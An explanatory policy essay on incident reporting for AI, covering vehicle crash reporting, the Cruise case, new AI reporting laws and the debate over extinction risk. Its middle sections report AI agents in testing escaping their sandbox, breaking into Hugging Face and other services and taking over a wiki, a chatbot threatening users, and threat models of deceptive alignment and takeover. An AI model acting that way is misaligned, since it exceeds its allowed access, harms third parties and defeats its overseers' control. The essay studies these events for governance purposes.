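Automated driving has the best-developed reporting system of any use of AI. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, ordered more than 100 companies to report crashes. The order covers automated driving systems, which do the driving themselves, and driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, which a human has to supervise. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so a company can't avoid reporting a crash on the grounds that the software switched itself off at the last moment.

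Originally, companies had to report a serious crash within one day of learning about it and send an update on the tenth day. A crash was serious if it killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag, involved a pedestrian or cyclist, or left a vehicle needing a tow. Companies reported less serious crashes of automated driving systems every month. NHTSA amended the order in 2021, 2023 and 2025. Since June 2025, companies have had five days to report serious crashes, and the monthly reports have covered only crashes with more than $1,000 of property damage. A driver-assistance crash no longer counts if a tow was its only serious consequence. These changes reduce companies' paperwork for minor crashes, but they also remove reports of some crashes that could have revealed a fault before it hurt anyone.

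NHTSA's first crash figures for driver-assistance systems could not show which company's system was the most dangerous. Of the 392 crashes reported in about ten months, 273 involved Teslas, but Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, whereas other manufacturers often hear of a crash only if a customer complains. NHTSA also had no figures for how far each company's cars had driven with the system on.

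An order to report crashes also misses dangerous behaviour that doesn't end in a crash. In autumn 2025, cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, recorded robotaxis run by Waymo illegally passing buses that had stopped for children. Waymo updated its software, but the school district recorded at least five more violations in November, and in December the company recalled about 3,000 vehicles. Without the district's cameras, Waymo might have believed that the first update had worked.

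#### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the robotaxi tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. She survived with serious injuries.

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, according to Quinn Emanuel, the law firm the company hired to investigate. Cruise left it out of its first written reports to NHTSA. In meetings with officials, staff played a video of the crash and expected the officials to notice the dragging without being told, but a poor internet connection sometimes interrupted the video. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars, said it had not seen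 the dragging in its meeting with Cruise and had learned of it from another agency.

The consequences took 14 months:

- **October 2023.** The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on the 24th, and the company halted its driverless cars nationwide two days later.
- **June 2024.** California's utilities commission, which regulates ride-hailing and driverless passenger services, imposed a penalty of $112,500.
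- **September 2024.** Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for its incomplete reports.
- **November 2024.** Cruise admitted to filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to a criminal fine of $500,000.
- **December 2024.** General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service, on which it had spent more than $10 billion.

The three penalties total about $2.1 million, a trivial sum for General Motors. Losing the permits hurt far more because Cruise could no longer run its service in its most important city. General Motors attributed its exit to growing competition and the cost of expanding, so the suspension was probably one cause among several. The case also shows the value of requiring companies to report to more than one agency, because officials can compare the reports and notice if a company has left something out.

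#### What the crash rates show

Waymo publishes its mileage, so researchers can calculate crashes per mile. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same cities. The driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. In Waymo's later figures, which cover 127 million miles up to September 2025, its cars had 91% fewer serious-injury crashes.

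Insurance claims show the same pattern. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo and colleagues, 2024) counted two bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's cars. Human drivers from the same areas would have had about 26 over that distance. Waymo still had 90% fewer such claims when compared only with people driving recent car models, which have better safety equipment.

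Waymo employees took part in both studies. The figures for human drivers are partly estimates, since police records miss many minor crashes. Neither study could show an effect on deaths. US roads have roughly 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so the expected number in 57 million miles of average human driving is less than one.

In *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), who work independently of Waymo, compared about 2,100 crashes of automated and driver-assisted vehicles with 35,000 crashes of human-driven ones. The automated vehicles did better in most situations, but their odds of crashing were about five times those of human-driven vehicles at dawn and dusk and twice as high in turns. The study had no mileage data, so it is better evidence of which conditions are difficult than of how often the vehicles crash.

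Studies of Waymo measure harm, which few studies in this field do, but they compare its cars with human drivers rather than regulated driverless cars with unregulated ones. Waymo's cars may be safe because regulators demanded it, or because the company knew that one bad crash could ruin its business. Comparing strict California with more permissive Arizona would not show which, because Waymo runs much the same software in both states. Regulation may also improve the industry's average safety by removing companies such as Cruise, an effect that studies of Waymo alone can't detect.

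### What AI companies must report

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have since written reporting duties for other kinds of AI.

| Law | What companies must report | Deadline | Start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents, to national authorities | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread violation | In practice December 2027, with the other high-risk duties |
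| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents, to the AI Office | "Without undue delay" | August 2025 (enforceable since August 2026) |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents, to the state | 72 hours | January 2027 |

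Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes.

Under the AI Act, an incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The last category could cover a CV screener that discriminates against women. But the deadline for reporting runs from when the provider becomes aware of the incident, so a provider that never compares men's and women's scores may never discover the discrimination or report it.

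The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models defines "undue delay" more precisely. For example, companies that signed it have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that the code also requires companies to consider near misses, which the Act never mentions. For instance, a company must reassess its safety framework if near misses suggest that its risks are no longer acceptable. Under the code, a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing". This is weaker than the protection pilots have, because the Commission can still fine a company that reports.

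California's definition is narrower. It covers injuries or deaths from tampering with a model's weights or losing control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the California Assembly's analysis of the bill describes as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that dangerously deceives its developer, except in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The report can be short. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025), it must give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, describe it briefly, and state whether it involved the company's internal use of a model.

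Members of the public can also report incidents through a portal run by Cal OES, the state's emergency office. Large developers must regularly send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

### The Hugging Face incident as a test of reporting

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The incident was an early test of these reporting duties.

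Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to go public, announcing on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had got into part of its infrastructure. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the company had also gone to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July, but did not yet know that its own models were responsible. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) shows that OpenAI made the connection only on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face already had.

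OpenAI (2026) published its account the next day, about ten days after the attack began. It later said the models had also used accounts on four other services, and that it would notify the owners directly.

The delay in July looks more like a failure to notice than a decision to stay silent. What OpenAI knew earlier is less clear. Mission Local reports that the company acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May but limited the outside investigators to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had investigated and fixed the problem. Aviation investigators would treat those questions as central, because a missed warning is often the easiest thing to correct.

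#### What the authorities learned, and what they asked

California received no mandatory report. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold". The break-in injured nobody and caused no catastrophe, and KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. KQED adds that companies have to report even qualifying incidents only to the state, whereas Californian companies that lose personal data to hackers have to disclose the breach.

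The office defended the narrow threshold, telling Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Too many trivial reports could indeed obscure the important ones, but NASA sorts through roughly 100,000 aviation reports a year, and only a handful of companies develop frontier models. California could require a confidential report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to someone else's computers, even if no one is hurt. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues likewise argue in *Trust but Verify* that the state must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

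In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The state's attorney general opened an investigation and later subpoenaed the company, according to CBS News (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). With subpoena powers, the attorney general can demand answers to the questions that the outside researchers agreed not to investigate.

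Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, as 高 reports. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose model had attacked three organisations, had informed EU officials. Both accounts can be true if the companies told officials after going public. According to Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, the Commission was in talks with the companies by 31 July. It later used its formal power to demand information, and in early December it was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a report that formal investigations could begin that month or in January, about half a year after the attack.

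OpenAI did file a serious incident report with the Commission over a separate event, in which its agents took over a German wiki. The Commission confirmed the filing in September but did not say when it received the report. Hennis doubts that the law required the report, since the event killed nobody and disrupted no critical infrastructure. Bad publicity over the summer may have made the company more willing to report a doubtful case.

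A report to one government does not necessarily reach the others. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, warned in November that such incidents are often international and likely to recur, and said the EU was pursuing the issue through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, according to Uuk. Unless governments share reports, a regulator in Brussels could miss a warning that California already has, much as TWA missed the warning from United.

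### What incident databases can measure

Public databases also record failures that no law requires anyone to report. Rowe and colleagues describe two of the largest. The OECD's monitor uses language models to search international news and lists more than 17,000 incidents. The AI Incident Database has more than 1,600 reports, which contributors submit from news, industry and academic sources. The totals differ at least partly because the databases collect and count events differently.

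Incident databases are most useful as collections of cases. One well-documented failure is enough to show that something can go wrong, so a hospital that plans to offer patients a chatbot can look up how earlier ones failed and test for the same faults. A sudden cluster of similar cases can also help a regulator decide what to investigate. But journalists seldom see a company's logs, so entries based on their reports often describe the damage but leave the cause unclear.

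Incident databases are much less useful for judging whether a rule works. They don't record the accidents that a rule prevented, and a new reporting duty can raise the number of reported incidents even while the actual number falls.

Researchers can sometimes estimate how many incidents the databases miss by using a method that biologists use to count fish:

estimated total = incidents in A × incidents in B ÷ incidents in both

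The overlap between two incident databases can be used to estimate the total number of incidents. If database A contains 300 incidents, database B contains 200 and 60 appear in both, then B contains a fifth of A's incidents. If B also contains a fifth of all incidents, there were about 1,000 in total. This works only if the incidents in the two databases were collected independently. Databases that rely on the same newspapers overlap too much, so the estimate comes out too low.

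Mandatory reports could provide incident data that does not depend on press coverage. However, California's law exempts these reports from public records requests (CounselStack). The state will publish anonymised, aggregated summaries each year from 2027 (McGuireWoods, 2025), but researchers cannot match a yearly total against individual entries in a database.

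## How this approach differs from the view that AI will probably destroy humanity

Fines, lawsuits and incident reports make a technology safer over time because people survive each failure and can correct its cause. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, think this process cannot work for AI that is smarter than humans, because the first serious failure would kill everyone. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues for stopping development of such AI.

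### Three positions

Yudkowsky and Soares start from the way companies make AI models. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a model's outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and nobody can read the model's aims off those numbers. The aims may differ from what the training rewarded, just as evolution gave humans a taste for energy-rich food and humans then invented sweeteners without calories. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superhuman system with strange aims would have reasons to get rid of people and would be clever enough to succeed. Even if it didn't hate people, they might switch it off or compete with it for resources.

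They want an enforced international halt. Yudkowsky would count only an effective treaty as a success and calls anything less "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death", according to The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*. MIRI researchers drafted such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model, track AI chips to check compliance, and ban research that brings superhuman AI closer.

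The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect something much less dramatic than the destruction of humanity. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed societies greatly but over decades. Such changes are slow because a new method has to become a product, people have to adopt it, and organisations have to rearrange their work around it. Electric generators had little measurable effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because factories had to change their layout first. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

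Narayanan and Kapoor favour ordinary regulation in each sector and resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. For example, they would protect people from AI-written phishing emails with better filters and browsers, since a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about how the sender will use it. They describe their forecast as a median outcome, not a certainty, and leave out military AI. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that "normal" does not mean predictable.

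Some people hold a position between these two. They think AI may soon become extremely dangerous but don't think disaster is the likely result. *Radical Optionality*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, assumes there is a real possibility that AI will change the world within ten years as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. It also assumes that nobody knows what risks this will bring and that governments need years to build the capacity to manage them. The bills in Congress that would require tests or approval for frontier models, or create emergency powers, fit this position.

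| | Halt | Testing and licensing | Normal technology |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What supporters expect | Superhuman AI made with present methods probably kills everyone | Very powerful AI may come soon, with unknown risks | Effects spread over decades and people stay in control |
| What they want | An international ban with inspections | Tests before release, expert regulators, emergency powers | Regulation by sector, and resilience |
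| Cost if they are wrong | Lost medical and economic benefits, and great power for whoever enforces the ban | Needless delay, or too little protection | Possibly a disaster that nobody can repair |

A halt would also need laws, inspectors and penalties. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a ban requires monitoring and strict enforcement, and cite the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as partial precedents. American law could make a ban harder to impose. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind AI models, though not their weights. They also think classifying AI research would be a "prior restraint", a ban on speech before publication, which American courts seldom allow. All three camps therefore rely on institutions, but disagree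 about which should act and how soon.

### Do failures give warning?

Engineers mostly learn to build safe machines by watching unsafe ones fail. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this method won't work for superhuman AI. Engineers can correct a system while it is weak, but its behaviour at that stage is poor evidence of what it will do once it is strong enough to resist correction.

Whether people can repair a failure matters enormously when companies release one model after another. Suppose that each release carries a 1% chance of a failure that nobody can undo. The chance of at least one such failure over 50 releases is

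1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 1 − 0.605 = 39.5%

Now suppose developers also have smaller, repairable failures and learn enough from them to make each release a tenth less risky than the last. The risk falls from 1% to 0.9%, then to 0.81%, and so on. The total risk over 50 releases is about 9.5%, and further releases add almost nothing.

The 1% is invented, and the first calculation assumes that it stays constant and that the releases are independent. Independence is the more doubtful assumption. If there is instead a 1% chance that present methods cannot control superhuman AI at all, and no danger otherwise, the total risk is 1% whether companies release one superhuman model or 50. Yudkowsky and Soares also believe that all such systems share a flaw, but they consider it close to certain, so they expect that the first superhuman model would almost certainly destroy humanity.

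Narayanan and Kapoor reply that organisations test a system on unimportant tasks before they trust it with important ones. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it stole them from a shop, the owner would switch it off and the maker would redesign it. This is a good answer to the fear that an AI system will take an order too literally, but a weaker one to the fear of "deceptive alignment", in which a system behaves well in tests and does harm once it has enough power.

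Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. Developers can examine a model's internal workings, which they couldn't do with a human spy, and can use other AI systems to detect lies. The experiments by Goyal, Cen and Ho support this view only in part, because the lie detectors did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of lies.

A long run without disaster would not settle the dispute. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) notes that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. At 95% confidence, nine successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%. Fifty harmless AI releases would be compatible with a rate of almost 6%, and ruling out a rate of 1% would take about 300. Even then, the result would apply to future systems only if they resembled earlier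 ones, and pessimists argue that superhuman systems will not.

### Do capabilities outrun lawmaking?

The EU's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law, and its duties for high-risk systems will start more than three years after that. AI models change much faster. METR, a non-profit that tests them, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts it at up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks, and estimates that it doubles about every 3.6 months.

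The SAFE AI Act, one of the proposals before Congress, would give regulators 18 months before most of its measures start. At METR's rate, the horizon would double five times in that period, from 27 hours to 864, or about five months of full-time work. A safety test designed when the law passed could therefore be useless by the time it applied.

This extrapolation may well fail, and a time horizon is easy to misread. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. It found that tasks taking humans 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those taking 30, whereas difficulty rose steadily for longer tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling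 time changed by less than 10% under different assumptions about how long humans need. The horizons themselves were less certain than the doubling time, because a systematic error in the human times could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

METR's tasks also favour work that a computer can check. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and that the models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.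 Part of the gap may come from Naam's method, since he has to convert scores on another index into time horizons, and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone. But a gap that large suggests that a model with a 27-hour horizon cannot necessarily do 27 hours of a company's ordinary work.

#### AI that speeds up AI research

The pace could also increase if AI does more of the research. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Their central estimate was that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

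Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. In the same week as the report, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

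Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation is naive because research may slow down once it depends on judgement, scarce chips or long experiments. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

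METR's findings make it more plausible that AI will advance faster than legislators can respond, and that there will be little time to learn from one model before the next is released. They are much weaker evidence about how quickly hospitals and employers adopt AI, and no evidence about whether a superhuman system would turn against people.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the speed of research matters little, because most of AI's benefits and harms come when people use it. *AI as Normal Technology* gives medical examples of slow adoption. A widely sold program for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals, and regulators such as the FDA slow adoption further. This argument has two gaps. Kapoor and Narayanan concede in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that an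 attacker doesn't need to wait for organisations to change. And the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did their damage during a test, before anyone had adopted them.

The essay *AI is not normal technology* argues that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, that would not show that they will stay gradual, or that AI resembles earlier technologies in other ways.

Legislators can partly solve the problem of speed by writing laws that don't depend on what a model can do. A duty to report break-ins and liability for negligence still apply when the model improves, so they suit fast progress better than a list of approved tests does. These laws would not help if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the first failure would kill everyone.

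### Can companies control what they build?

A misaligned AI system, one that acts against its developer's or user's intentions, would not necessarily cause human extinction. According to a Lawfare review of their book, Yudkowsky and Soares leave three questions open: how hard it is to align AI, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

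The first two questions can be put as a product:

chance of takeover = chance that the system is misaligned × chance that it then succeeds

Someone who sees a 50% chance that an AI system will be misaligned, and a 20% chance that a misaligned system would succeed in destroying humanity, arrives at a 10% chance of that outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares put both probabilities near 100%. Much of the disagreement between them and more moderate critics is about the second probability, for which there is hardly any evidence because nobody has observed a superhuman system.

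Narayanan and Kapoor think that controlling AI involves more than alignment. A company can limit what a system may access, require a person's approval for important actions, and keep records, just as a bank does not rely only on the honesty of its staff. They expect the market to encourage such controls because a poorly controlled product makes too many errors to be worth buying. They cite driverless cars, where the careful Waymo outlasted the more aggressive Cruise. They also think that most people's idea of superintelligence is incoherent.

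Market forces helped make cars safer partly because crashes are visible and people can tell which company made the car. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that social media turned out differently, since its harms are hard to trace to a product and regulators were slow. Frontier AI may resemble social media in this respect. In May 2026 METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that deals with AI research and found that the evidence did not adequately support the report's conclusion. METR considered one piece of that evidence, a survey on the use of a model, too small and too loosely worded to reveal much about the overall risk. Anthropic is one of the companies most vocal about safety, and if it can publish a weak safety case, customers and regulators shouldn't take other companies' assurances on trust.

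This criticism does not show that control is impossible. A weak safety case could hide a safe model as easily as a dangerous one. It does support outside testing, which people in the middle position want and which Narayanan and Kapoor can accept too. They object more strongly to what they call extraordinary intervention, which they recognise by three marks:

- The government restricts an activity because of harms that have not yet occurred.
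- The burden falls on people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as the maker of a tool that criminals misuse.
- Officials bypass the normal process of lawmaking, for instance by emergency decree.

Narayanan and Kapoor think a measure needs a stronger justification the more of these marks it has. A law requiring approval before a frontier model's release would have the first two marks but not the third, because Congress would have passed it. The FDA's approval of medical devices also has the first mark, yet they treat it as part of ordinary regulation. Their test is therefore better for ranking measures than for separating acceptable from unacceptable ones.

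### Would rivals abroad comply?

A country that halts AI development gains little safety if another country carries on, and Kapoor and Narayanan think no government can stop other countries for long. Nuclear treaties work to some extent because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to make. The knowledge needed to build AI models is widespread, and training is becoming cheaper. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that models anyone can download are only months behind the best. A ban would therefore need ever stricter enforcement, and a single breakthrough in cheap training could defeat it after society had neglected its other defences.

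Supporters of a halt answer that AI has a bottleneck too, because developers need large numbers of advanced chips, which inspectors can track more easily than ideas. MIRI's researchers believe their proposed treaty would work technically if governments adopted it today, but concede that new methods could undermine it and that the political will does not yet exist.

Political will depends partly on how dangerous leaders believe AI to be. Suppose a government values winning the race to superhuman AI at 100 and extinction at −1,000. If it puts the chance of extinction at 5%, the expected value of building such AI is 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45, so it goes ahead. At 10%, the expected value is −10, and it would prefer that nobody build it. Two governments that both put the chance at 10% could agree to stop, but without inspections, each may fear that the other will build it anyway and decide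 to try to get there first. Treaties therefore need both a shared belief in the danger and a way to detect cheating.

Narayanan and Kapoor are less worried about races between countries because accidents mostly hurt the country that allows them. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations. The comparison with power stations is fair for hospital software, but it leaves out military AI, where governments have the strongest reason to cut corners. It also leaves out accidents that cross borders, such as an escaped agent that attacks foreign computers.

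Less ambitious agreements may be easier to reach. Uuk reports that the EU renewed its push for a global pact on AI after Donald Trump's party lost both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and that a group of researchers and politicians asked the EU to back Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI. Even a short delay can be useful. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing a model before release can give defenders time to fix weaknesses that attackers would use it to exploit.

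### Harms that add up

Existential risk includes human extinction and the permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) that it need not come from a single superhuman system. She calls a sudden AI takeover a "decisive" risk. An "accumulative" risk builds up as many smaller harms weaken a society, until a shock it could once have absorbed causes a collapse. For example, deepfakes could erode trust in news and elections while AI-assisted attacks weaken infrastructure and job losses destabilise the economy. A large cyberattack might then do damage the society can't recover from.

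Suppose that a country can cope with losing any one of its power grid, payment system and trusted sources of news, but not all three at once. If each fails in 10% of years, independently of the others, all three fail together in 0.1% of years (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If AI doubles each rate to 20%, the joint rate rises to 0.8%, eight times as high. The regulators of electricity, banking and media would each see the rate double in their own sector but miss the eightfold increase. The real joint rate would probably be higher, because a power failure can also stop payments.

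Narayanan and Kapoor share Kasirzadeh's concern about inequality, surveillance and the decline of a free press. They doubt that such harms would end civilisation, and they blame people and companies pursuing their own interests more than the attackers in her account. The evidence for such a collapse is thin, as societies have survived wars, depressions and epidemics that hit several institutions at once.

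If Kasirzadeh is right, though, rules against fraud, insecure software and biased decisions also reduce existential risk. A ban on superhuman AI would do little about the danger Kasirzadeh describes, because existing systems could cause it. Governments would need someone to track harms across sectors, which a regulator responsible only for hiring or medical devices has no reason to do.

### Should governments wait for proof?

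Many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%, and MIRI's treaty proposal discusses what governments should do even if it is "only" that high. Cost-benefit analysts usually multiply the probability of an outcome by its value. A 10% chance of losing eight billion lives then counts as 800 million expected deaths, which would justify almost any precaution.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject this calculation because nobody can justify the 10%. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules. But an AI takeover has no precedent and no reliable model, so estimates of its probability differ by orders of magnitude. Restrictions could also increase the danger, for example by leaving defenders with worse tools than attackers.

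"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could reveal this. It compares this to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before more observations removed the uncertainty. The comparison is imperfect because astronomers could track the asteroid without bringing it closer, but researchers may not be able to learn how a superhuman system behaves until someone has built one.

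Casper and colleagues object to the broader demand that governments regulate AI only on strong evidence. They argue that the available evidence is biased because companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Researchers also tend to study what they can easily measure, such as openly racist output, and may neglect subtler bias.

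Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence with the tactics of the tobacco and oil industries, which emphasised uncertainty to delay regulation. The comparison fits some AI harms better than others. By the mid-1960s there was strong evidence that smoking kills, and today there is good evidence that some AI systems discriminate. There is no comparable evidence that AI will cause human extinction, so someone who asks for it isn't necessarily stalling. Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the 17 people who wrote a prominent call for evidence-based policy had industry ties that the article did not disclose. Those ties are a reason to read the article carefully, but they do not refute it.

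The most useful part of this approach is its distinction between substantive rules and process rules. Substantive rules restrict what companies may make or sell, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process rules make companies document, test or disclose, like a requirement for nutrition labels. When regulators don't know how harmful a product is, they may have good reason to delay a substantive rule, which might forbid something harmless, but they have reason to adopt process rules quickly, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

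Process rules have drawbacks too, and can create paperwork without making anyone safer. Still, the camps come closer to agreeing on them than on any other policy. Casper and colleagues list Narayanan and Kapoor among those who want strong evidence first, yet even they recommend transparency duties, reporting of harmful events and whistleblower protections, because these help whether or not AI turns out to be a normal technology. Yudkowsky would consider these measures hopelessly inadequate, but a government that wanted to enforce a halt would need the same information about who is training which models.

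The two sides disagree most sharply over models that anyone can download. Narayanan and Kapoor favour these models because they spread power and give defenders better tools. People who fear superhuman AI object that nobody can recall a dangerous model once it has been released. No compromise satisfies both sides, because a developer must either publish a model's weights or withhold them.

### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

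Some critics say that talk of extinction diverts attention from people whom AI is harming now. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or emphasised AI's benefits. They then rated how much various risks worried them.

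Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Whatever they had read, they worried much more about immediate harms than about existential ones. This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that more concern about one danger leaves less for another.

The experiments measured opinions shortly after people had read a few headlines. Concerns about extinction and present harms may still compete when legislators, journalists or charities divide up limited time and money, which the experiments did not measure. A congressional committee that spends a month on frontier models can't spend the same month on hiring software. But public alarm about AI may also help to pass laws on both kinds of harm, and Illinois and California have adopted rules on both frontier models and discrimination at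 work. Researchers could study this by counting the hearings, bills and research grants devoted to each kind of harm before and after warnings of extinction became prominent in 2023.
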